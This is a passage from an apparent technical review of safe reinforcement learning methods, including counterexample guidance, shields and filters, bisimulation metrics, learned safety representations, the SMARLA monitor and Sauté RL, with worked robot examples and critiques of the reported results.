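2. A statistical test monitors how often episodes end in a violation. After at least 50 samples, it interrupts exploration if the violation probability is more likely than not to exceed λ.
3. The algorithm updates the boxes. If the agent has found an unsafe state in a safe box, the algorithm splits that box. It also merges neighbouring boxes that have the same label and similar transition probabilities.
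4. An optimisation program searches the model for counterexamples. A counterexample is a minimal part of the model in which some policy reaches an unsafe state with a probability above λ. The program favours actions that the agent currently values highly, because the agent is most likely to choose them.
5. The agent trains offline on these counterexamples by replaying recorded transitions. A replay that ends in an unsafe state brings a penalty, which lowers the values of the actions that led there. The agent then returns to the real environment.

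As in SARSA-RS, the agent chooses its actions from the full state, because the boxes only determine which experiences it replays. The offline training makes risky actions less likely, whereas a shield blocks them.

Ji and Filieri tested the method in two versions of a grid world, on a slippery frozen lake and in a simulation of a Mars rover. They compared it with the same learning algorithm without guidance and averaged the results over ten runs.

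| | Ground states | Boxes | Safety rate without guidance | Safety rate with guidance | Reward without guidance | Reward with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete grid | 3,200 | 30 | 0.299 | 0.572 | 0.924 | 0.99 |
| Frozen lake | 64 | 50 | 0.339 | 0.443 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Continuous grid | infinite | 41 | 0.548 | 0.687 | 0.753 | 0.78 |
| Mars rover | infinite | 149 | 0.681 | 0.775 | 0.947 | 0.86 |

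The results imply that the method reduced violations by about 29% on average, with reductions ranging from 16% on the frozen lake to 39% in the discrete grid. The abstract gives the average reduction as 40.3%, but that is the average relative increase in the safety rate, calculated from the same data. The abstract also gives a 29.1% improvement over an earlier method that adjusts the reward to encourage safe behaviour. This corresponds to about 19% fewer violations and comes from only two environments. The benefit is still substantial, and the reward was lower only for the Mars rover, by about 9%.

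The safety rates in the table are all below the targets, which were 0.65 for the frozen lake and 0.8 elsewhere. The rates probably include the many violations early in training. In the discrete grid, the agent did reach the target quickly and needed no offline training after the first 1,000 episodes.

### Why an unexplored hazard counts as safe

The rule about unsafe boxes covers only states that the agent has visited, and the model initially labels the whole environment safe. Suppose a building has two staircases and the robot has fallen down one of them. The model now has an unsafe box around that staircase but still labels the other safe. No counterexample can include a fall down the second staircase because none has been recorded, so offline training can't discourage the robot from going near it.

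A shield, by contrast, needs a model that includes everything that might happen, so it keeps a region blocked until the engineer can rule out a violation. This is a better default when a single accident is unacceptable, but it requires knowledge that the agent in Ji and Filieri's experiments didn't have.

More training improves the model, but only through further violations. Ji and Filieri prove that every reachable unsafe state will eventually lie in an unsafe box. The proof assumes that the agent always has some chance of trying every action, so it eventually enters every reachable unsafe state. The agent also has to gather evidence before it gets any help. In the discrete grid, an average of 70% of episodes end in a violation when learning is unguided. At that rate, the agent would have 35 violations in its first 50 episodes, before the first offline phase can begin.

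Even with a complete model, the agent may not learn the optimal safe policy. Ji and Filieri show that the agent eventually learns a policy that is safe and earns the maximum reward, if one exists. If every policy with the maximum reward is unsafe, the agent can still learn one of them, and guidance would then only make it follow that policy less often during training. The two-state corridor is such a case, since the robot earns most by always going. Ji and Filieri acknowledge the problem and suggest that the engineer would have to relax the requirement or decide whether reward or safety has priority.

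The boxes also have a minimum size, which can hide a safe route. If two hazards are 30 centimetres apart and the boxes are at least 50 centimetres wide, the gap between them may remain labelled unsafe even after the agent has passed through it without harm. The guidance then discourages the agent from using the gap but can't completely prevent it from doing so.

### GenSafe: correcting actions with an average cost

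*GenSafe* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2024) adds a coarse model to existing safe learning algorithms for the early stage of training, when an agent has too little data to estimate costs accurately from the full state. It places the states recorded so far, which in one task have 76 readings each, on a plane so that similar states are close together. It then divides the plane into 100 clusters and the actions into a grid. For each cluster x and action a, it calculates the average recorded cost C̄(x, a) and the frequency T̄(x, a, x′) of moves to each other cluster x′.

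When the learning algorithm proposes an action, GenSafe looks for the closest action that satisfies two conditions:

C̄(x, a) ≤ d_s

C̄(x, a) + γ Σ_x′ T̄(x, a, x′) V̄(x′) ≤ d

Here d_s is a limit on the immediate cost, and V̄(x′) is the further cost that the model predicts from cluster x′ under the current policy. GenSafe switches itself off once the learning algorithm's own cost estimates are accurate enough, because the coarse model's errors don't disappear with more data.

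Unlike a shield, this model isn't conservative, because it averages costs over each cluster. If 1 in 20 recorded steps with some action in a cluster was unsafe, the average cost is 0.05, and the model allows the action under an immediate cost limit of 0.1, even if all the unsafe steps came from one identifiable part of the cluster. The same averaging let the robot with the night logs drive into people.

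However, blocking a cluster after a single unsafe step would probably be impractical here. With 20,000 recorded steps, each cluster has 200 on average. If 1% of all steps were unsafe and spread at random, about 87% of the clusters would contain at least one unsafe step. Real hazards are more concentrated than that, but 100 clusters are still few for 76 readings.

GenSafe treats an untried action in a known cluster as risky, whereas counterexample guidance treats it as safe until the agent has an accident. Zhou and colleagues suggest assigning such actions about half the maximum cost and setting d_s below that value, so that they fail the first condition.

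Zhou and colleagues added GenSafe to four algorithms and tested it on eight simulated tasks with five random seeds each. GenSafe reduced the average number of violations over the first 30 rounds of training in every combination. The final rewards were similar, but the agents took longer to reach them. Using an ordinary neural network instead of the coarse model brought almost no improvement in safety, which suggests that merging states made the limited data useful. They note that the agent still has to enter unsafe regions before it can avoid them, so the method can't guarantee complete safety.

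### Can a shield leave the best reward intact?

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues) proves that blocking actions need not lower the reward an agent can reach, although engineers often assume it does. A safety filter checks each action the agent proposes and replaces it if necessary. In the paper's terminology, a filter works on the original state, whereas a shield works on a finite abstraction. A perfect filter always produces a safe action and never changes an action that was already safe. An action is safe if, after taking it, the agent can be certain of avoiding failure forever by continuing to act safely.

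Their theorem assumes that the agent learns with a perfect filter in place, starts from a safe state and keeps the filter after training. If it learns an optimal policy for this filtered environment, it earns as much reward as the best policy that never causes a failure. This is because the agent can take any safe action by proposing it, and the filter replaces any unsafe proposal with a safe action, so the behaviours available to the agent are exactly the safe ones.

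The shield here must prevent all violations, which is stricter than limiting expected cost. In the two-state corridor, a robot with a perfect filter therefore earns 0.5 instead of the 0.55 possible under the cost limit. A shield for a non-zero risk limit would need extra information in the state to track the risk already taken.

The theorem also requires the agent to learn from the reward of the action that the filter carried out. A penalty for proposing an unsafe action changes the problem. In the larger grid world of Alshiekh and colleagues, agents that received such a penalty settled on a suboptimal path. The only agent to find the best path had no penalty and could propose three actions in order of preference. An agent without a penalty that proposed one action at a time did not find it, so the guarantee about the final reward doesn't ensure that an agent will reach that reward in a limited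 training time.

Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on a simulated car, in one task with obstacles and one with a circular course. One filter used a neural network to estimate whether the current state was safe. It allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred with either unfiltered baseline. The other simulated the car taking the proposed action and then trying to brake, and it allowed no violations in five runs per task. With both filters, the final reward was at least as high as with the baselines. Neither filter meets the definition of a perfect filter. The braking filter, for example, rejects an action whenever its own emergency manoeuvre fails, even if a better manoeuvre would have worked. The experiments therefore suggest that an imperfect filter does not necessarily lower the reward.

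A shield on a grid is perfect only if all the states in each cell have the same safe actions. This is less demanding than cost-preserving aggregation, because the states can have different transition probabilities as long as the same actions are safe in all of them. In the corridor with the stairs, the 1-metre grid meets this condition, because forward moves become unsafe at exactly 9 metres, which is a cell boundary. The 2-metre grid doesn't, because it also blocks safe moves between 8 and 9 metres, but the robot has no reason to make those moves, since its desk is at 8.5 metres. The reward stays the same as long as the shield permits every action of at least one of the best safe policies. The 4-metre grid doesn't meet even this weaker condition, and it prevents the robot from making its delivery.

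The satellite experiment of Brorholt and colleagues suggests that such losses occur in practice. Agents that learned in the original coordinates had an average return of 1.123 without a shield, 0.786 with the shield from the original grid and 1.499 with the shield from the transformed grid. The original grid had over six times as many cells, yet its shield wrongly blocked a large area around the central obstacle. The number of cells is therefore a poor predictor of how much reward is lost to a shield. The high return with the transformed shield must come from easier learning, because a shield only removes options and can't raise the best possible return. The paper gives no error ranges for these returns, so the size of the differences is uncertain.

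An engineer usually doesn't know the best safe policy in advance, so can't check directly whether a shield permits it. A practical test is to split every cell in half, recompute the shield and train the agent again. The finer shield permits everything the coarser one did, and possibly more. If the return rises by more than the usual variation between training runs, the coarser shield was probably blocking useful actions. If it doesn't, the original grid may be fine enough, or both shields may be blocking the same useful actions.

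## Learned representations that group states by reward or value

An engineer can draw a grid over an angle and a distance, but not over a camera image with thousands of pixels. For inputs like these, a neural network called an encoder can learn to turn each observation into a short list of numbers, the embedding, which the policy then usually acts on. An encoder rarely gives two observations exactly the same embedding. But policy networks tend to respond similarly to similar inputs, so placing two observations very close together has almost the same effect as merging them. The encoder learns which observations to place close together from its training signal, which is often the reward.

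### The bisimulation metric

Ferns and colleagues introduced the bisimulation metric in 2004 to measure how differently two states behave. It adds the difference in their immediate rewards to the discounted distance between the states that follow. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, write it as

d(s, s′) = max_a { |R(s, a) − R(s′, a)| + γ W(s, s′, a) }

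W is the Wasserstein distance between the distributions over next states that action a produces from s and from s′. It is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where moving a probability p over a distance d takes p × d of work. These distances are themselves values of the metric, so the definition is recursive. A program can compute the metric by starting with all distances at zero and applying the formula repeatedly. After n rounds, the error is at most γⁿ/(1 − γ) times the largest difference in reward. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, 66 rounds bring the error below 0.01.

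Suppose the parcel robot can only drive forward. From a dry corridor it reaches the desk with probability 0.9 and gets stuck with probability 0.1. From a wet corridor, both probabilities are 0.5. The robot earns 1 at the desk and nothing if it gets stuck. The task ends in either case, so these two states are at distance 1. Neither corridor has a reward, so only the second term contributes to the distance between them. Turning the dry corridor's probabilities into the wet corridor's means moving a probability of 0.4 over a distance of 1. With γ = 0.9, the corridors are 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 apart.

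Ferns and colleagues proved that this distance bounds the difference in optimal value:

|V*(s) − V*(s′)| ≤ d(s, s′)

The two corridors have values of 0.81 and 0.45, so the bound is exact in this case. It can be loose in others, because the metric compares every action, including those an optimal agent would never take. If the robot could hand its parcel to a colleague in either corridor for a reward of 0.9, both corridors would have a value of 0.9, but the distance between them would still be 0.36.

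### A guarantee that covers only reward

Neither the formula nor the bound includes cost. The empty and occupied corridors in the two-state example differ only in cost, so the distance between them is 0, and an encoder that matched the metric exactly would give them the same embedding.

Some harms do affect the distance, because they also reduce reward. Suppose one route always leads to the desk, while on another the robot falls down the stairs 5% of the time and loses its parcel. The two routes are then 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 apart. The fall affects the distance only as one undelivered parcel, even if the robot hits someone as it falls.

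A natural repair is to add a cost term with a weight κ:

d(s, s′) = max_a { |R(s, a) − R(s′, a)| + κ|C(s, a) − C(s′, a)| + γ W(s, s′, a) }

The new distance separates the empty and occupied corridors by κ. It also avoids the ties that arise when a merging test compares r − λc, because a higher reward can no longer offset a higher cost. For any λ between 0 and κ, the difference in immediate penalised reward between two states is at most the sum of the first two terms of the distance. The distance therefore bounds the difference in the best achievable value of r − λc for every such λ. However, it doesn't solve a problem bisimulation metrics have with rare signals.

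### When rewards are rare

Comparing every action is impractical in large problems, so many encoders use a version of the metric that covers only the agent's current policy π. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric*, give it as

d^π(s, s′) = c_R |r^π(s) − r^π(s′)| + c_T W^π(s, s′)

Here r^π is the average immediate reward under π, W^π compares the next states under π, and c_R and c_T are weights, with c_T below 1. Training the encoder minimizes the squared difference between d^π and the distance between the two embeddings.

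The distance between two states is at most c_R/(1 − c_T) times the largest difference in average reward. Until the agent finds a reward, this limit is zero. The encoder's targets are then all zero, and it can meet them by giving every image the same embedding. A robot that has not yet delivered a parcel might stop distinguishing the depot from the top of the stairs. The same can happen to a robot that always waits, even if deliveries are possible, because r^π covers only the actions it takes. A cost term wouldn't help before the first accident, because all recorded costs are zero until then.

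Liang and colleagues replace the actual rewards with random draws from a predicted reward distribution, whose spread they keep above a minimum. They prove that this prevents the expected distances from all being zero. But if the predictor gives two states the same average, only noise separates them. With a standard deviation of 0.1, c_R = 1 and c_T = 0.9, states can be up to 1.13 apart from noise alone, whether or not they differ meaningfully. The useful information has to come from the predicted averages. The predictor learns these from rewards summed over several steps, so they can differ between states a few moves before a reward. Liang and colleagues report better exploration than recent baselines in MetaWorld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, and Maze2D, a set of mazes.

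*Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) corrects a different fault in the policy-based version. In its example, the policy chooses at random between two actions in each of two states. One action earns 0 and the other earns 1, but the action that earns 1 differs between the states. The average reward is 0.5 in each, and the metric gives a distance of 0 although the policy behaves differently. The corrected version compares the rewards of individual actions before averaging, which gives an immediate difference of 0.5.

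That calculation also gives 0.5 when it compares the first state with itself, because two independent draws of the action often earn different rewards. The revised distance therefore partly measures how random the rewards are. Zhang and colleagues also let the balance between immediate rewards and later states change during training. They added both changes to two existing methods, MICo and SimSR, and report better returns on nine image-based control tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite and three from MetaWorld.

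Tao and colleagues extend the metric to states from two different MDPs, for example a simulator and the building it represents. They derive bounds on how much reward a policy may lose when it moves from one to the other. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the distance between matching states can reach 0.9 even if the rewards agree exactly and the transition probabilities differ by at most 0.01 in total variation. These bounds, too, cover only reward, so a simulator with the right rewards and transitions but the wrong collision costs would be at distance 0 from the real building.

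### Training an encoder on labelled hazards

An encoder can instead learn from safety labels. Doan, Le and Ta (2025), in *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning*, label a state unsafe if it is a violation or if a single action could cause one. For two observations with embeddings z and z′, the training loss is

‖z − z′‖²  if both are safe or both are unsafe

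max(0, 10 − ‖z − z′‖²)  otherwise

The first line pulls observations with the same label together, and the second pushes observations with different labels apart until the distance between them is at least √10 (about 3.2). A second loss penalises embeddings that another network can't use to reconstruct the image.

During learning, the agent keeps a buffer of up to 100 embeddings of unsafe states it has visited. At each step it compares the embedding of its current state with ten of these. If the average distance is below 2.5, it treats the state as unsafe and, with probability 0.95, checks the action it was about to take using action values learned in related tasks. If the action's value is below the average for that state, the agent replaces it with a random action that passes the check.

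An earlier method, which Doan and colleagues call domain priors, applied the same action check in every state. Almost every state has some action with a below-average value, so the check also blocked harmless moves far from any hazard. Testing the state first limits the check to states where the agent might need it.

They tested the idea on three 9-by-9 grids with one, two or three lava crossings between the start and the goal. The agent sees an image of the whole grid and can turn left, turn right or move forward. It receives a reward only for reaching the goal, and stepping into lava ends the episode. The baselines were a deep Q-network (Q-learning with a neural network), two variants that learned from embeddings trained without safety labels, and a deep Q-network with domain priors. Each method trained for 200,000 steps with three random seeds.

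The new method earned the highest returns on the grids with one and three crossings, although its results varied widely on the harder two grids. It had far fewer violations than the baselines without a safety mechanism. The agent with domain priors had even fewer, but it stayed near the start and earned no reward. The published results are learning curves without a table of numbers, and three seeds are too few to settle small differences. The test of transfer is also limited, because only the grid with three crossings was new to both the action values and the encoder. The action values came partly from the grids with one and two crossings, and the encoder was trained on the grid with one.

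The method handles rare violations by learning the labels in advance and storing unsafe embeddings in a separate buffer, so that thousands of safe ones can't displace them. The buffer fills only when the agent makes mistakes, but the encoder has already placed similar hazards close together, so the method can mark other lava cells as dangerous after one accident beside a lava cell. The encoder might place a new kind of hazard among the safe embeddings, and the agent would then skip the action check.

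The loss also pulls all safe states together, including the start and the square next to the goal, so the embedding would be a poor basis for choosing a route. Doan and colleagues avoid this problem because their policy still learns from the image and uses the embedding only for the safety check, much as AlwaysSafe uses its merged states to calculate cost.

### Predicting the worst cost ahead

A safe-or-unsafe label says nothing about a hazard several steps away. An encoder could learn to predict the expected total of future costs instead, but Cen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Feasibility Consistent Representation Learning for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this total is hard to learn when costs are rare, because it changes abruptly. Their method, FCSRL, predicts a feasibility score, the largest discounted cost ahead:

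F^π(s, a) = E_π[max_t γᵗ C_t]

If costs are 0 or 1, a run scores γᵏ when its first violation is k steps away and 0 when it has no violations. As γ approaches 1, the expected score approaches the probability of at least one violation.

Suppose the robot is three steps away from scraping along a wall, and the scraping will last three steps at a cost of 1 each. With γ = 0.9, the score is now 0.73, rises to 1 as the robot reaches the wall, stays at 1 during the scraping, and then drops to 0. The discounted total starts at 1.98, rises to 2.71, and then falls to 1.9, 1, and 0. Cen and colleagues prove that, along any single run, the score changes by no more on average than the total does.

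The encoder also learns to predict the embeddings of the next few states from the current one and the agent's actions, so it can keep learning even while costs are zero. The feasibility score can't indicate a hazard until the agent has recorded a violation.

The tests used six tasks with numerical readings and three with images, all from Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robots that must reach goals, press buttons or push objects without entering hazards. Cen and colleagues combined their encoder with two standard algorithms that adjust a cost penalty during training, PPO-Lagrangian and TD3-Lagrangian. The baselines included the raw state, encoders that predict the next state or the agent's action, and an otherwise identical encoder that predicts total cost. FCSRL earned more reward than the baselines on most tasks, while the costs of most methods settled near the limit. They also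 removed parts of the method one at a time, with a cost limit of 10:

| | Reward: PointGoal2 | Reward: PointButton1 | Cost: PointGoal2 | Cost: PointButton1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 12.7 ± 2.4 | 10.7 ± 2.3 | 10.0 ± 7.8 | 9.8 ± 6.0 |
| Without next-state prediction | 10.3 ± 2.9 | 10.5 ± 2.6 | 9.4 ± 8.5 | 9.6 ± 5.5 |
| Without the feasibility score | 7.1 ± 2.7 | 9.0 ± 2.9 | 9.8 ± 9.4 | 10.2 ± 5.8 |
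| Embedding only, no raw state | 5.9 ± 3.3 | 7.3 ± 4.3 | 9.7 ± 0.8 | 9.6 ± 6.3 |

The average costs are all close to 10 because the algorithm adjusts its penalty to keep them there. A better representation therefore increases the reward the agent can earn within the limit. On PointGoal2, the feasibility score raised the reward from 7.1 to 12.7. On PointButton1, the gain from 9.0 to 10.7 is smaller than the spread of the results. The costs vary even more, so some agents were probably well over the limit.

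In the last row, the policy received only the embedding, and its reward on PointGoal2 fell by more than half while its cost stayed about the same. A reward-only metric fails in the opposite way. Cen and colleagues suggest that the embedding loses details relevant to reward, such as the distance to the goal, so in the tasks with numerical readings they also give the policy the raw state. In the image tasks, the policy receives only the embedding. With CURL, a contrastive encoder trained without costs, the policy was so cautious on one of the three image tasks that its reward and cost were both near zero. With SPR, another such encoder, the policy exceeded the cost limit on the other two.

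Cen and colleagues also varied the cost limit from 5 to 40 on two tasks. FCSRL's advantage over its closest competitors was largest under strict limits and almost disappeared above 30, where even an agent that ignored cost would have stayed within the limit. This supports their claim that the representation helps with safety in particular. But a cost of 10 means about ten unsafe steps per episode, so these agents had plenty of violations to learn from. The experiments provide little evidence about harms that might occur once in thousands of episodes.

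In *Q-Supervised Contrastive Representation*, Yang, Xu and Zhang (2025) take the separation further by learning one representation for reward and another for cost, using only recorded data. An agent may then recognise a familiar hazard next to an unfamiliar goal, even if the two never appear together in the data. They prove that their representation is coarser than one from a bisimulation metric and still preserves the optimal policy. Their method achieved almost zero violations in more than half of the benchmark tasks, while the best earlier algorithm did so in a quarter. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* keeps the original state features and adds learned safety information to them.

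### Predicting violations from action values

States grouped without any cost signal can still be useful for predicting violations. Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023), in *SMARLA*, built a monitor that watches a trained agent and raises an alarm when it expects a violation. The monitor needs no access to the agent's observations or the inside of its network, only to the values the agent assigns to its actions. It divides these values into buckets of width d and merges two states if every action falls into the same bucket in both:

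⌈Q(s₁, a)/d⌉ = ⌈Q(s₂, a)/d⌉ for every action a

This approximates merging by optimal action values, using the agent's own estimates instead of the true values. The next step adds safety information. Zolfagharian and colleagues ran each agent for 2,200 to 4,000 episodes and labelled every episode safe or unsafe. They then trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to estimate the probability of a violation from the abstract states visited so far. The monitor raises an alarm when the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for this probability reaches 50%.

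They tested it for 1,000 episodes on each of three tasks. In Cart-Pole, a cart balances a pole, and a violation occurs if the cart moves too far from the centre. In Mountain-Car, a weak car has to build up speed to climb a hill and must not cross the left border. In the third task, a car drives on a three-lane highway and must avoid collisions.

| | Cart-Pole | Mountain-Car | Highway |
|---|---|---|---|
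| Ground states → abstract states | 424,962 → 1,659 | 247,035 → 13,171 | 115,730 → 136 |
| Violations predicted | 99 of 99 | 132 of 132 | 40 of 59 |
| False alarms | 11 | 2 | 46 |
| Average step of the alarm | 41 | 21 | 4 |
| Average steps left before the violation | 105 | 74 | 3 |
| Fewest steps left | 67 | 57 | 1 |

In the first two tasks, the monitor predicted every violation and left at least 57 steps to respond. It did much worse on the highway task, where it missed a third of the collisions. More than half of its alarms there were also wrong, if the correct predictions and the false alarms come from the same decision rule. Zolfagharian and colleagues thought the monitor might lack information in this task, so they also recorded how often the agent visited each abstract state. This improved accuracy later in the episode but raised the number of false alarms to 67. The episodes continued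 after each alarm, so the experiments tested prediction but not whether an intervention would have prevented the violation.

### Why action values can contain a warning

In all three tasks, a violation also reduces reward. A highway collision brings a penalty of −10 and ends the episode. Zolfagharian and colleagues modified Mountain-Car so that crossing the left border ends the episode with a reward of −200, whereas an ordinary step gives a reward of −1. Cart-Pole has no explicit penalty, but the agent earns a reward of 1 per step, and leaving the track ends the episode. With γ = 0.99, a cart with 10 steps left has a value of about 9.6, while one with 100 steps left has a value of about 63. The buckets in that task are 0.11 wide, so an agent with accurate values would put the two carts in different abstract states.

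The action values don't identify the cause of a low reward. In Cart-Pole, an episode also ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, which doesn't count as a violation. A cart about to leave the track and a cart about to drop its pole could have similar values. The random forest may still distinguish them, because it uses the values of both actions and all the abstract states visited earlier in the episode. A policy that acts only on the current abstract state wouldn't have that history.

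If violations don't affect reward, accurate action values contain no warning of them. The empty and occupied corridors would share an abstract state for any bucket width, and the monitor would have to give both the same probability of a collision. Learned values are never perfectly accurate, however, and narrow buckets might pick up small errors that happen to identify particular states. Mountain-Car still had 13,171 abstract states, enough to preserve a lot of incidental detail. The experiments can't separate this effect from the loss of reward. One could separate them by training an agent on a reward that violations don't change and measuring how many violations the monitor still predicts.

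## Adding safety information to the state: safety representations and Sauté RL

The methods so far remove or compress parts of a full description of the situation. Other researchers think the usual state already contains too little information for safety. It includes the robot's position and surroundings, but not how much harm the robot has already done this round or how close it is to doing more. These researchers add that information to the state, an approach called state augmentation.

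### When the robot has already spent its budget

Suppose the parcel robot begins each round by crossing a crowded lobby. However carefully it drives, it bumps into somebody half the time, at a cost of 1. It then comes to a doorway where people are always queuing. Pushing through delivers the parcel for a reward of 1, but bumps somebody else at a cost of 1. Waiting brings no reward or cost. The limit is a total cost of 1 per round, and this time the robot may never exceed it.

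At the doorway, the robot's position, battery charge and parcels are the same whether or not it bumped anybody in the lobby, so a robot that observes only these must behave the same way in both cases. If it pushes through with any probability above zero, some rounds will end with a cost of 2, which is over the limit. It therefore has to wait every time and earns no reward. A robot that also observes its accumulated cost can push through if it bumped nobody and wait if it bumped somebody. It earns an average reward of 0.5 and never exceeds the limit.

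The usual state therefore merges the situation where the budget is intact with the one where it is spent. The merge is cost-preserving, because pushing through has the same cost and leads to the same place in both. But cost-preserving aggregation protects only the expected cost. If the limit of 1 applied to the average, the robot could push through half the time without tracking its history. Its expected cost would be 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and its expected reward 0.5, the same as for a robot that keeps count, although a quarter of its rounds would include two bumps. In general, a policy that uses only the state and the step number can match the expected cost and reward of one that also tracks its spending, because it can take each action in each state equally often at each step.

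### How Sauté RL keeps count

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, make the remaining budget part of the state. ("Sauté" is short for "safety augmented".) The budget z starts at the limit d, and after a step with cost C_t it becomes

z_{t+1} = (z_t − C_t)/γ_c

where γ_c is a discount factor for costs. The division accounts for later costs counting less. With γ_c = 0.9, a robot that spends nothing in the first step sees its budget grow from 1 to 1.11, because a cost of 1.11 in the next step counts as only 1. In the experiments γ_c is 1, so the rule is plain subtraction. The new budget depends only on the present state, action and budget, so the enlarged state still has the Markov property.

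The method also changes the objective. The agent receives its normal reward while the remaining budget z is at least 0, and a penalty of −n at every step once z is negative. Costs can't be negative, so z never recovers after falling below zero. (Sootla and colleagues write the task as minimising a cost, which is the same with the signs reversed.) The result is an ordinary MDP with no separate cost limit, so an engineer can implement the change as a wrapper around the environment and use any standard learning algorithm.

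The main theorem for Sauté RL assumes bounded rewards, a closed and bounded set of actions, and transition probabilities that vary continuously. For any finite penalty n, some optimal policy depends only on the state and the remaining budget. As n grows, the optimal values converge to those of a problem with an infinite penalty. In that problem, a policy with any chance of exceeding the budget has an infinitely bad value, so every policy with a finite value stays within the budget with probability 1.

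A finite penalty only approximates the safety constraint. Suppose that near the end of an episode, a shortcut adds 1 to the reward but has a 0.1% chance of exceeding the safety budget, with one step left for the penalty to apply. At n = 200, the expected penalty is 0.2, so the optimal policy takes the shortcut. Raising n to 10,000 would prevent this, but very large penalties are hard to learn from. In a double-pendulum balancing task, Sootla and colleagues found more extreme episodes at n = 10,000 and 100,000 than at moderate values, which they attribute to numerical problems. The average task score was highest at n = 1,000.

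### What the experiments measured

Sootla and colleagues added the budget to the state in three standard algorithms and tested each on swinging up a single pendulum, with a limit of 30. They ran 100 test episodes for each of five random seeds. None of these episodes exceeded the limit, while algorithms that applied the limit to the average exceeded it in some episodes.

Sauté RL also tests removing the budget from the state while keeping the penalty. On the double pendulum, the agent became too cautious, leaving much of its budget unused and doing its task worse. On the single pendulum, the removal did little damage. Every episode there started from nearly the same position, so the agent had used about the same amount of its budget by any given step and could manage without tracking it. An engineer who tested only on the single pendulum might wrongly conclude that the state doesn't need to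 include the budget.

Two further tasks were Reacher, in which a robot arm has to avoid a region, and Point Goal, in which a simulated robot has to reach a goal near a hazard. All the methods in the table build on TRPO, a standard policy gradient algorithm, or on a close relative of it. CPO and the two Lagrangian methods limit the average cost, while the CVaR method limits the average cost over the worst episodes. The figures are costs per episode during training.

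| | Reacher, limit 10: mean | Reacher: 99th percentile | Point Goal, limit 20: mean | Point Goal: 90th percentile | Point Goal: 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO, no limit | 18.15 | 19.36 | 16.18 | 52.00 | 55.08 |
| CPO | 9.95 | 13.18 | 17.92 | 52.00 | 58.04 |
| Lagrangian | 6.44 | 14.85 | 19.21 | 52.00 | 55.05 |
| PID-Lagrangian | 5.68 | 10.94 | 18.24 | 52.00 | 59.78 |
| CVaR | 7.81 | 17.41 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 33.02 |
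| Sauté | 4.51 | 9.12 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In Point Goal, the agent with no limit had an average cost below 20, but at least a tenth of its episodes had a cost of 52 or more. Limiting the average cost didn't require the other methods to reduce these high-cost episodes, so the table compares them on a standard they weren't designed to meet. Sauté RL had a slightly lower task score, 2.77 against 2.89 to 2.96, but the spread within each method was about 0.5.

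Sauté RL did not fully meet its own standard. A mean of 0.19 with a 99th percentile of zero implies that the few episodes with any cost averaged about 19 or more, so some probably exceeded 20. Sootla and colleagues also report a few violations when testing the finished policies in this environment, and note that the method doesn't address violations during training.

Adding the budget to the state also lets an agent train with many limits at once, because the limit is the starting value of z. Policies trained with random limits between 5 and 100 kept to limits of 40 and 80 more reliably than policies trained only at 60.

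### Does the budget help under an average limit?

Adding the budget to the state should not change the best achievable reward under an average limit, but it may make a good policy easier to learn. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) argue in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* that the addition is often crucial even then. Their example is two paths that cross inside a hazardous region. Each path is safe as a whole, but a robot that switches paths at the crossing spends too long in the hazard. The example matters mainly when varied starting positions or random movements lead the robot to the crossing by both paths, because a robot that always arrives by the same path can stay on it.

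In their experiments on the single pendulum, a Lagrangian method with the budget in its state kept its average cost within the limit almost throughout training, while the same method without the budget had trouble converging. Their explanation is that an agent without the budget learns of a violation only after the episode, whereas an agent with it can see at every step how much allowance is left. The comparison used three seeds and default settings, and they acknowledge that tuning would help the method without the budget.

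The same work also varies the limit during training, starting with a strict limit and relaxing it towards the target. In the harder Safety Gym tasks, raising the limit from 10 to 25 in steps of 5 generally lowered the cost during training without much effect on reward. The agent needs more experience because it learns a series of policies instead of one. Every version still had a burst of violations at the start, since the agent had no other way to discover what was dangerous.

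### Learning how near a hazard is

The remaining budget measures how much more harm the agent is allowed to cause, but not how close the next hazard is. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* adds an estimate of that distance to the state. The paper addresses the risk that heavy penalties early in training will teach an agent that everywhere is dangerous, after which it hardly explores.

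The researchers first demonstrated this in Island Navigation, a grid world where an agent must reach a goal without stepping into water, which brings a penalty and ends the episode. They made four versions of the island, picked one at random for each episode, and showed the agent an image of the whole grid. One deep Q-network received only the image. It learned to assign low values to every state and moved back and forth between two or three cells near the start until the episode timed out after 100 steps. It avoided the water but rarely reached the goal. A second network also received the number of moves to the nearest water. It assigned low values to cells beside the water and high values to cells further away, explored more of the island, and learned to reach the goal.

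The extra number strictly added no information, because anyone can count the moves from the image. Island Navigation differs in this way from the doorway, where the robot's state lacks something it needs. The Island Navigation test shows that an agent may fail to extract a safety feature that is present in its state, and that supplying the feature directly can fix this. The researchers supplied the true distance, so the test doesn't show whether an agent could learn to estimate it well enough.

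Their full method, SRPL, learns one from experience. After each episode, it labels every visited state with the number of steps until the next unsafe state, up to a fixed horizon. States in episodes without a violation get the horizon as their label. A network then learns to predict the whole distribution of labels, with a loss of

−log(probability that the network gave to the recorded label)

Suppose the parcel robot has been at one spot near the stairs ten times. It fell one time step later on two of those visits, two time steps later on three, and not at all on the other five. The loss is lowest when the network predicts 20%, 30% and 50% for these outcomes. SRPL appends the prediction to the state, or to the encoder's output if the agent receives images, and the policy learns from the combined input.

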